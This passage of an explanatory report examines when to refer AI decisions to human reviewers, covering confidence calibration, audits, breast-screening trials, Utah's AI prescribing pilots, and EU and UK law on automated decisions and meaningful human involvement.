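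Signals from inside a model can be much better than its stated confidence. For a small model with about four billion parameters, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.55 for stated confidence, 0.70 for token probabilities and up to 0.84 for a checking model that used the small model's internal activity. In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2024), Strong, Men and Noble had language models find diagnoses in reports of spinal scans. The stated probabilities of their best small model were off by 27 percentage points on average, compared with one point for a classifier that used the model's internal states. Yet the stated probabilities were almost as good for choosing which cases to refer. Averaged over all referral rates, accuracy on the cases not referred was 98.8% with the stated probabilities and 99.7% with the classifier.

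Checking models can also improve on a plain threshold for image classifiers. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained one to spot the errors of a group of networks that read medical images. On one set of chest X-rays, a plain threshold had to refer 9.5% of cases to reach 99.7% accuracy on the rest, whereas the checking model referred 4.3%. Across twelve datasets, it reduced a combined measure of error by 68% on average. Some of this improvement is hard to explain because, by the paper's formulas, the checking model's two inputs carry the same information whenever there are only two possible diagnoses. A hospital should therefore repeat the test on its own images.

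Leading models have become more accurate without always becoming better at estimating whether their answers are right. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 very hard questions on which models must also state their confidence. In August 2025, the top model got 25% right, and its confidence was typically about 50 percentage points away from its accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later got 46% right, but its calibration error was still 50, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The test exaggerates everyday overconfidence because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

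Some newer models are much better at declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark of factual knowledge, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In the autumn 2026 results of the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, which counts wrong answers against right ones, implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. If a firm referred to an adviser every question that the model didn't fully answer, Gemini would create more work for advisers than Claude, but far fewer errors would reach customers.

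### When referral by confidence helps

Referring cases to a human reviewer at random reduces errors if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI, so a confidence score is useful for choosing which cases to refer only if it reduces errors more than a random selection of the same size.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured that difference with small, fast AI models that chose actions in the video game *Doom* and passed their least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model. Across nine models, each tested with the options in two different orders, the gain over random referral closely followed AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). The model with the best ranking made 56% of its decisions correctly alone and 75% with referral. Referring exactly its mistakes would have raised this to 76%. The two most accurate models had AUROCs of about 0.6 with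 the options in the game's usual order and gained nothing over random referral. Good calibration didn't predict good ranking either.

The best model's gain over random referral fell from 15 percentage points to seven when Bailo shuffled the options, so its confidence had depended partly on the order of the options. The reviewer was also an AI rather than a person. Even so, a firm choosing between two AI systems should test how well each system's confidence scores pick out its errors on the firm's own cases, because the more accurate system may be worse at identifying which cases to refer.

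The best model's confidence mostly reflected the kind of decision. The model was right on 98% of fights and never right about when to leave, and its confidence scores were lower for decisions about leaving. Among decisions of the same kind, the scores identified the wrong ones no better than chance. An advice firm might find that its AI gives low scores to all old policies, whether or not it has read them correctly. Referring every old policy would then work about as well as using the score, and would be easier to explain.

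According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the automated cases as long as the cases in any band of scores are, on average, no more accurate than those above it. A firm can check this condition by sorting past cases into bands by score. Doku did so for 10,000 hospital stays that an AI had assigned to care pathways, and accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest. But only 3% of the cases scored above 0.8, so a hospital that wanted high accuracy would have had to send nearly all cases to staff.

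### Confident errors

Even perfectly calibrated scores leave some confident errors, such as the 12 expected among the firm's 600 drafts scored 0.98. There will be more if something misleads the AI the same way every time. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, one model gave the same wrong answer on every repeat for four of its nine errors, and the other did so for two of its eight. If a scanner skips the page with the pension guarantee, asking the AI ten times will probably produce ten drafts that recommend merging. Asking how confident it is won't help much, because it will be judging the same incomplete file.

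A threshold that refers uncertain cases to a human can be useless when the AI is confident in its errors. In one test in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), an AI gave many patients a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, so referral by uncertainty alone was not workable. A system that also learned when to defer still improved the F1 score, which balances missed diagnoses against false ones, by 17%.

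Catching these errors takes information that the confidence score doesn't contain. It can come from the page check suggested earlier, or from a second model that reads the original policy without seeing the first model's summary. The triggers described earlier that don't depend on confidence can catch some of the rest.

### When the caseload changes

A confidence score that was reliable at launch can become unreliable later. Suppose 100 of the firm's 600 drafts scored 0.98 begin to come from an insurer whose policies the AI has never seen, and the AI is right on only 86% of them. The 600 drafts now contain 24 errors instead of 12, which costs another £24,000 a month. The scores are the same as before, so the referral rate doesn't change.

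Rabanser and Papernot found this pattern when they distorted images and when they tested a cancer detector on scans from a different hospital. The further the new images were from the training data, the less well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Training a language model to state its confidence more accurately helps only partly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 to 10 percentage points on familiar tasks, but only from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. (These figures average the model's ratings over several answers that agreed.)

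Doku distinguishes between an AI that lacks data and one whose data are out of date. In an experiment on predicting film ratings, the confidence score was based on how many past ratings the system had for the viewer and the film. For new viewers, the remaining predictions became more accurate as more of the least certain ones were dropped. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping 10% of the predictions helped, but after dropping 25% the rest were less accurate than the full set. Having many old ratings gives the system good evidence of a viewer's past tastes, but those tastes may have changed. Disagreement among five models was a better, though imperfect, guide to which predictions were wrong.

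An advice firm has the same problem if a familiar insurer rewrites its terms. The AI has seen thousands of that insurer's policies and will probably remain confident.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested referring the cases where the AI was least confident, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy on the automated cases always rose as the AI referred more, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose less than for the others, or fell. On a task of comparing pairs of sentences, automating only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest. On a task of identifying hair colour, accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group fell.

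An AI can be confidently wrong when it relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so an AI can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis.

For example, suppose the AI is right about 70 of 100 customers in some group. It scores 60 of its drafts above the threshold, but only 36 of those are right, so accuracy on the automated drafts is 60%, compared with 70% without referral. If the advisers get 95% of the other 40 right, the group still receives fewer bad recommendations overall, 26 instead of 30. Whether referral harms a group overall therefore depends on the advisers too, and Jones and colleagues measured only the automated cases.

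Later work has found similar gaps, but not in every comparison. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), referring uncertain cases made income predictions more accurate overall, but the AI's rate of wrongly predicting a low income still differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied predictions of whether pupils would answer questions correctly. The AI abstained at nearly the same rate for girls and boys (19–22%), but more often for older pupils (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%).

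*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose the firm's 250 drafts at 0.93 include 225 for customers who have always worked in the UK, and the AI gets 95% of those right. The other 25 are for customers who have worked in several countries, and it gets 75% right. The average is exactly 93%, so an overall check would find nothing wrong, even though the second group is five times as likely to get a bad recommendation.

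Lowering the AI's confidence scores for a group to match its accuracy for that group sends more of the group's members to a person, which has drawbacks. Sargeant and colleagues note that in consumer credit, people with thin credit histories tend to get uncertain predictions, so these applicants wait longer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgement. They argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in the UK.

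Jones and colleagues had more success with models trained to be about equally accurate for every group. With these models, referral improved accuracy for every group. But the developers had to know which group each training case belonged to, and a firm may not have that information.

### Auditing the automated cases

The random sample of automated drafts recommended earlier has to be large enough to reveal a change. A sample of 100 would be too small to show whether the error rate on drafts with 0.98 confidence had doubled from 2% to 4%, as in the example of the new insurer. The firm should expect four errors at a rate of 4%, but it would also find four or more about 14% of the time if the rate were still 2%.

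With a sample of 500 and a threshold of 16 errors for taking action, the firm would have an 85% chance of noticing an error rate of 4%, and just under a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%. At £60 a review, the audit costs £30,000. The firm could spread the reviews over five months, at 100 a month, but if the rate has already doubled, the extra errors would cost £120,000 in that time.

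Checking only where something has changed costs much less. If the firm checks 30 of the new insurer's drafts and acts on three or more errors, it has about an 81% chance of noticing that the AI is right on only 86% of that insurer's drafts. If the AI were right on 98%, the firm would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. This audit costs only £1,800, but it can't detect a change that nobody thought to look for, so the firm also needs the general sample.

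The audit also needs reliable answers. If ten of 500 drafts were wrong, an adviser who is right 95% of the time would flag about 34 as wrong, and roughly 25 of those would be right. The firm should therefore have a panel of experts recheck the flagged drafts. For pension transfers, it can do this before the money moves, so that the customers in the sample benefit too.

### Recalibrating and tightening the threshold

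The firm can also use the audits to recalibrate the scores. It sorts the checked drafts into bands by score and replaces each band's score with the share that were right. In the miscalibrated example, checking 50 of the drafts at 0.93 would cost £3,000 and should turn up about ten errors, instead of the three or four implied by the score. Correcting that band's score alone would save £60,000 a month.

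The firm should decide in advance what will make it refer more cases, so that managers under pressure to cut costs can't explain away a bad result. The conditions should include an audit that finds too many errors, a new insurer, a new version of the AI, and even a rewording of the question that asks for the model's confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent words, the confidence scores for 4–9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A sudden change in the referral rate is also a warning, and it costs nothing to monitor, but a steady rate doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

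Referring every case from an unfamiliar insurer is also cheaper than raising the threshold for all insurers. Referring the new insurer's 100 drafts would cost £16,000, while automating them costs £28,000 in errors. Raising the threshold above 0.98 would send all 600 drafts to advisers, which would cost £96,000 to avoid £48,000 in errors.

While advisers handle the new insurer's policies, the AI can keep drafting recommendations that nobody sends. If its next 28 drafts are all correct, the firm can be 90% confident that the AI is right on more than 92% of such policies, and can resume automating them.

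## What happened when referral was tried in clinics

Breast screening programmes have divided decisions between AI and radiologists for hundreds of thousands of women, far more cases than the few hundred drafts that an advice firm's audits cover. Biopsies and later diagnoses show many of the mistakes.

### Breast screening with two readers

Swedish clinics invite women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each scan, and they can take difficult scans to a consensus meeting. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. German screening is similar.

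*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a pooled estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that scans are normal.

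AI can be used in this process in three ways. It can set how many radiologists read a scan, so that low-risk scans get one reader instead of two. It can clear the scans it rates as normal with high confidence and refer the rest to radiologists, and this is the only use that takes people out of a decision. It can also prompt a radiologist to look again after they pass a scan that it rates as highly suspicious.

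Researchers judge the results mainly by sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. They also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive, and some were already visible on the earlier scan.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Scans that the AI couldn't process got the ordinary double reading, as they would under referral by default.

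The radiologists could see every score. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists saw these marks only after first looking at the scan without them. They were told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false.

A person therefore still read every scan, though a low score could reduce the number of readers from two to one. MASAI did not test what happens when an AI clears women without a human reader.

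Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for workload and cancers found at screening come from an earlier report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the table, false alarms are recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

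| Result | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings without raising more false alarms. The effect on interval cancers is less clear. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's goal of showing that the rate would be at most 20% higher.

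Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, with only a small drop in the number that appeared later. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer between screenings, so doctors diagnosed 65 more in total. The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. A later screening would probably have caught some of the extra cancers. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would have done them no good. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

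The trial can't show which part of the method helped, because the scores, the marks, the instruction about the top 1% and the choice of one or two readers were all introduced together. All the reading took place at a single unit, where only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Still, the outcome is better than the earlier experiments would suggest, because in those an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

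A clinic that copied the cut-off of 10 might not get the same division of work. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule most of the scans from interval cancer cases would have had one reader.

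Other trials have divided the work differently. In one, ScreenTrustCAD, an AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. The review calculated an average across MASAI and two other prospective studies but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

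### Clearing the confident cases

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested something much closer to referral, using stored scans from eight German screening sites. The AI gave each scan a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to show cancer. It classified scans scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decided the scans in between.

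The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of scans and tested them on others. In the main setting, 97% of cancers in the first set scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal scans scored below the upper one. The table gives results from two sites whose scans were new to the AI, covering 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans cleared by the AI |
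|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, AI clears fewer and flags more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| Referral, AI clears more and flags fewer | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI did worse than an average radiologist across all the scans, but the two together did better than either alone because the AI outperformed the radiologists on the scans where it was confident. Changing the thresholds traded missed cancers against false alarms and workload. If the main concern was missing cancers, a programme could choose the fourth row, but it would have more false alarms than with one radiologist.

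The comparison was with one radiologist, but ordinary screening uses two. The researchers also included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so double reading counts as 100% sensitive by definition. Because this leaves out the cancers both radiologists had missed, the study can't show how many of those the AI would have found or wrongly cleared.

Leibig and colleagues also ran their simulation without radiologists taking part, combining the AI's confident answers with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier on an ordinary mix of scans. Radiologists might do worse if they received only the doubtful scans, just as the volunteers who sorted galaxies did worse on some kinds of cases. Vara, the company that developed the AI, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

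### The German study of everyday use

Vara's system went into everyday use at 12 German screening sites in a study called PRAIM. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women. Vara set the thresholds so that the AI would tag about 60% of scans as normal and rate about 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists still read the scans tagged normal, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

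If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared and showed where to look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings. The other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were for scans of patients with cancer.

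After statistical adjustment, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary reading, and recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment more than doubled the difference. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious scans in the comparison group.

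Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable scans, those with the same pair of readers and the same AI tag. They could not correct for reasons they hadn't recorded, so the comparison could still be unfair if radiologists also switched viewers when something about a scan worried them. A check for leftover bias found none, but it was too imprecise to exclude an effect of about 10% in either direction. MASAI's random assignment rules out this kind of bias.

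The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary reading. It would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group despite the "normal" tag, or about one in every 7,700 scans with that tag.

That figure may be too low. In the comparison group, where radiologists used their ordinary software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The gap could be due to chance, the choice of viewer, or automation bias, if the tag made radiologists look less carefully. Neither count includes cancers that everyone missed, because the researchers published the results before they had followed the women for two or three years.

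### Learning when to refer

In Leibig and colleagues' method, the developer looks for the two thresholds that work best on past scans. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces a learning-to-defer system called CoDoC. It uses past cases to estimate the AI scores at which clinicians are right more often than the AI, and it refers new cases with those scores to clinicians.

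CoDoC needs only the AI's score, so a hospital can add it to a system it bought and can't alter. It also smooths its estimates so a few unusual cases can't determine the thresholds. Smoothing made almost no difference when there were plenty of past cases, but it worked better than the simpler search at an American hospital with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main test used the records of 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading, referral produced 25% fewer false positives, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

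Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved only three of them. The two best systems were so much better than the radiologists that referral added nothing. To check whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained their rule on the test cases themselves, and even then it gained almost nothing. An advice firm could run the same check on its old cases before it hires advisers to take referrals.

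All these tests were retrospective, using decisions that clinicians had made before CoDoC existed. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, described the settings as "hypothetical". No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have followed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closest to a test of referral in clinics. It reports a trial run of Google's mammography AI, without CoDoC. The AI did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

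### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these screening studies, though with much lower stakes. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their faces with an app, and the AI chooses from eight creams and gels. Human oversight decreases as the number of patients grows.

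| Patients | What the physician does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Recommender arrangement |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | Full automation with complete review |
| After 500 | Checks a sample | Full automation with an audit |

Reports differ on the last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

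At every stage, some patients still go to a person. The AI refers a patient to a physician if its confidence is too low, according to KDXU. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot also excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. Nolla must tell the state about any harmful reaction within 24 hours and report how often physicians agree with the AI. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The check-ins catch some bad prescriptions that no physician reviewed.

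The case for the pilot resembles that for automated financial advice. Nolla says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and doubted that it could meet the standards expected of doctors.

An earlier Utah pilot sets a longer first stage. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and physicians check the first 250 in each class of drug, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Because this stage is measured in cases instead of months, a slow start doesn't shorten the test. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on the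 first five months of results. Doctronic's own physicians supplied those results, and the state has started an independent review.

### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 acne prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is *e*, the chance of 100 prescriptions without an error is (1 − *e*)^100. The table also gives the chance of no errors for all 500 patients in the first two stages.

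| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 | Chance of no errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

A run of 100 cases without an error makes an error rate of 5% very unlikely, but an AI that is wrong once in 100 cases would produce such a run more than a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, 100 error-free cases rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives approximately this upper limit.

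This calculation assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 60%, as in the earlier example of planted drafts, 100 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above about 5%. It also treats all prescriptions alike. If patients were spread evenly over the eight medicines, each medicine would have about 12 cases in the first stage, and 12 clean cases can't rule out an error rate of 20%. Doctronic avoids much of this problem by counting each class of drug separately.

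A perfect run is also unlikely. In Nolla's internal tests, the AI agreed with doctors in just over 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At that rate, physicians would disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some disagreements would be harmless differences of opinion, so it is better to decide in advance which ones count as errors and how many would delay the next stage, as with the conditions for tightening a threshold. A new version of the AI should go back to full approval.

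### What carries over to financial advice

MASAI's main result doesn't apply to a firm with one adviser per case. The trial showed that most scans can safely be read by one trained reader instead of two, whereas a firm that automates pension advice removes the only adviser. The best screening evidence for removing the last human comes from simulations and calculations made afterwards.

An error rate that is tolerable in repeated screening may be too high for a decision that nobody will look at again. A woman whose cancer the AI misses will normally have another scan within about two years, but the 58-year-old transfers the old pension only once.

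Screening decisions can also be checked sooner than investment recommendations. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a recalled patient has cancer, and Swedish researchers could count the interval cancers after two years. It may take a decade to see that a recommendation to invest was poor, and even then a good one may have lost money through bad luck. The firm's expert panel therefore has to judge each recommendation on what the firm knew at the time, without waiting for the returns.

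Few firms could match the size of these studies. At 1,000 requests a month, the firm in the example would take almost nine years to see as many customers as MASAI had participants. But it could copy the random assignment, which would stop advisers from choosing which cases to use the AI on, the way some German radiologists did. It could also run a new system silently on live requests before relying on its threshold, as the researchers did with Google's AI at the British sites.

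The warning system may transfer best. The adviser would write a recommendation first, and the software would warn them only if it found a guarantee in the policy that the recommendation didn't mention. If one warning in 11 were right, as in Germany, and checking each one took a full £60 review, the firm would spend about £660 for each guarantee it saved. A lost guarantee costs the customer in the example £30,000.

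Other services can also loosen review in stages, but the length of each stage should depend on how much harm an error could do. A wrong acne cream will most likely cause redness or dry skin, so 100 approved prescriptions may be enough to start with. If a wrong pension recommendation costs £30,000 and a £60 review would catch every error, review saves money if the AI is wrong more than once in 500 cases. To rule out an error rate that high, a pension firm would need about 1,500 cases in a row in which its advisers found no error, or 2,500 if they catch only 60% of errors.

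## What law and regulators require of the human decider

If staff simply pass on what the AI produces, a court or regulator may treat the AI's output as the decision, even if the firm describes its system as one in which the AI recommends and people decide. The firm then owes its customers protections it may not have planned for.

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

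A firm can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for someone at the firm to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused on grounds of trade secrecy to reveal which factors it used and how much each counted. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

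The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so a firm can break it even if no customer objects.

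Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. The court did not set a percentage for "strongly".

### Applying the ruling to referral

The lender in the earlier example approved applications with a repayment probability above 0.98, declined those below 0.10 and referred the rest. Its automatic refusals clearly fall under Article 22, so the lender must qualify for one of the three exceptions and let refused applicants reach a person. Automatic approvals have legal effects too, though approved applicants seldom have a reason to complain.

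Setting the lower threshold at zero, so that only people can refuse, may not be enough to satisfy the law. If loan officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score and look at nothing else, the lender's practice is close to what the German court described. The cases differ because SCHUFA was an outside agency, and a lender that builds its own AI can't claim that someone else holds the explanation. But a court could still find that the officers' refusals rested solely on the score.

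Pension advice is harder to classify because the customer has to accept it. The firm can argue that its recommendation to merge two pensions changes nothing until the customer agrees. But customers who can't judge the terms may follow the recommendation as readily as banks followed SCHUFA's credit scores. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle the point, because in that case the lender relied on the score, whereas here the customer would rely on the recommendation. A cautious firm would ask for explicit consent and offer a human review anyway.

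In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over software that suspended or removed drivers between 2018 and 2022, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). The software acted when it flagged possible fraud or when a driver's customer ratings fell below a threshold, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that no person took part in the decision. Uber has appealed. It could have used the ratings threshold to refer drivers to a member of staff instead of suspending or removing them automatically.

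### What the UK changed in 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow the later SCHUFA ruling. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

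According to the law firm Mills & Reeve in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), UK firms can now automate significant decisions on wider grounds, including their own legitimate interests. The EU does not accept legitimate interests as a basis for such decisions. UK firms that automate them must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

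The old restrictions partly survive for sensitive information such as health data. A firm can't fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the customer has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or a narrower exception based on substantial public interest applies. This could affect the pension AI, because a good system would ask about the customer's health, and asking could trigger the stricter rules.

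Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a firm can't avoid the safeguards just by adding an approval button. Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to evaluate things like a person's finances, health or behaviour.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An adviser with four minutes for each case has that opportunity, but may still not be meaningfully involved. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. These could cover, for example, a manager who approves 50 drafts with one click.

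### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published detailed draft guidance in March 2026. The ICO was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September. The final version of the guidance was due in the summer, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). The regulator does not appear to have published the final guidance by early December.

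In *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the draft, the ICO tells firms to consider together what the decision is, whether it is significant and whether a person was meaningfully involved. A firm that misidentifies the decision may put its reviewer at the wrong stage. In one of the ICO's examples, a hospital uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency. The sorting is an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it, even though a clinician will presumably see each patient later.

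Referring a case to a person can therefore itself be a significant decision. If a lender answers most applicants within minutes but takes three weeks to answer those it refers, an applicant who loses a house purchase because of the delay could argue that the referral harmed them.

The reviewer must play an active part, not a token one, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. For recruitment, Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. In the second stage of Utah's acne pilot, physicians review prescriptions afterwards, which would be too late to meet that description. Their review could still help provide the safeguards that an automated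 decision needs.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's view that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalized for overriding the AI. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

The second half of that condition matters because a low override rate doesn't by itself show careless review. Notes on what the adviser checked, or the share of planted errors the adviser caught, would be better evidence. Under the SCHUFA test, the reviewer's diligence matters less than how strongly the outcome depends on the score, so a lender that uses an outside agency's score could have careful staff and still find that the score counts as a decision.

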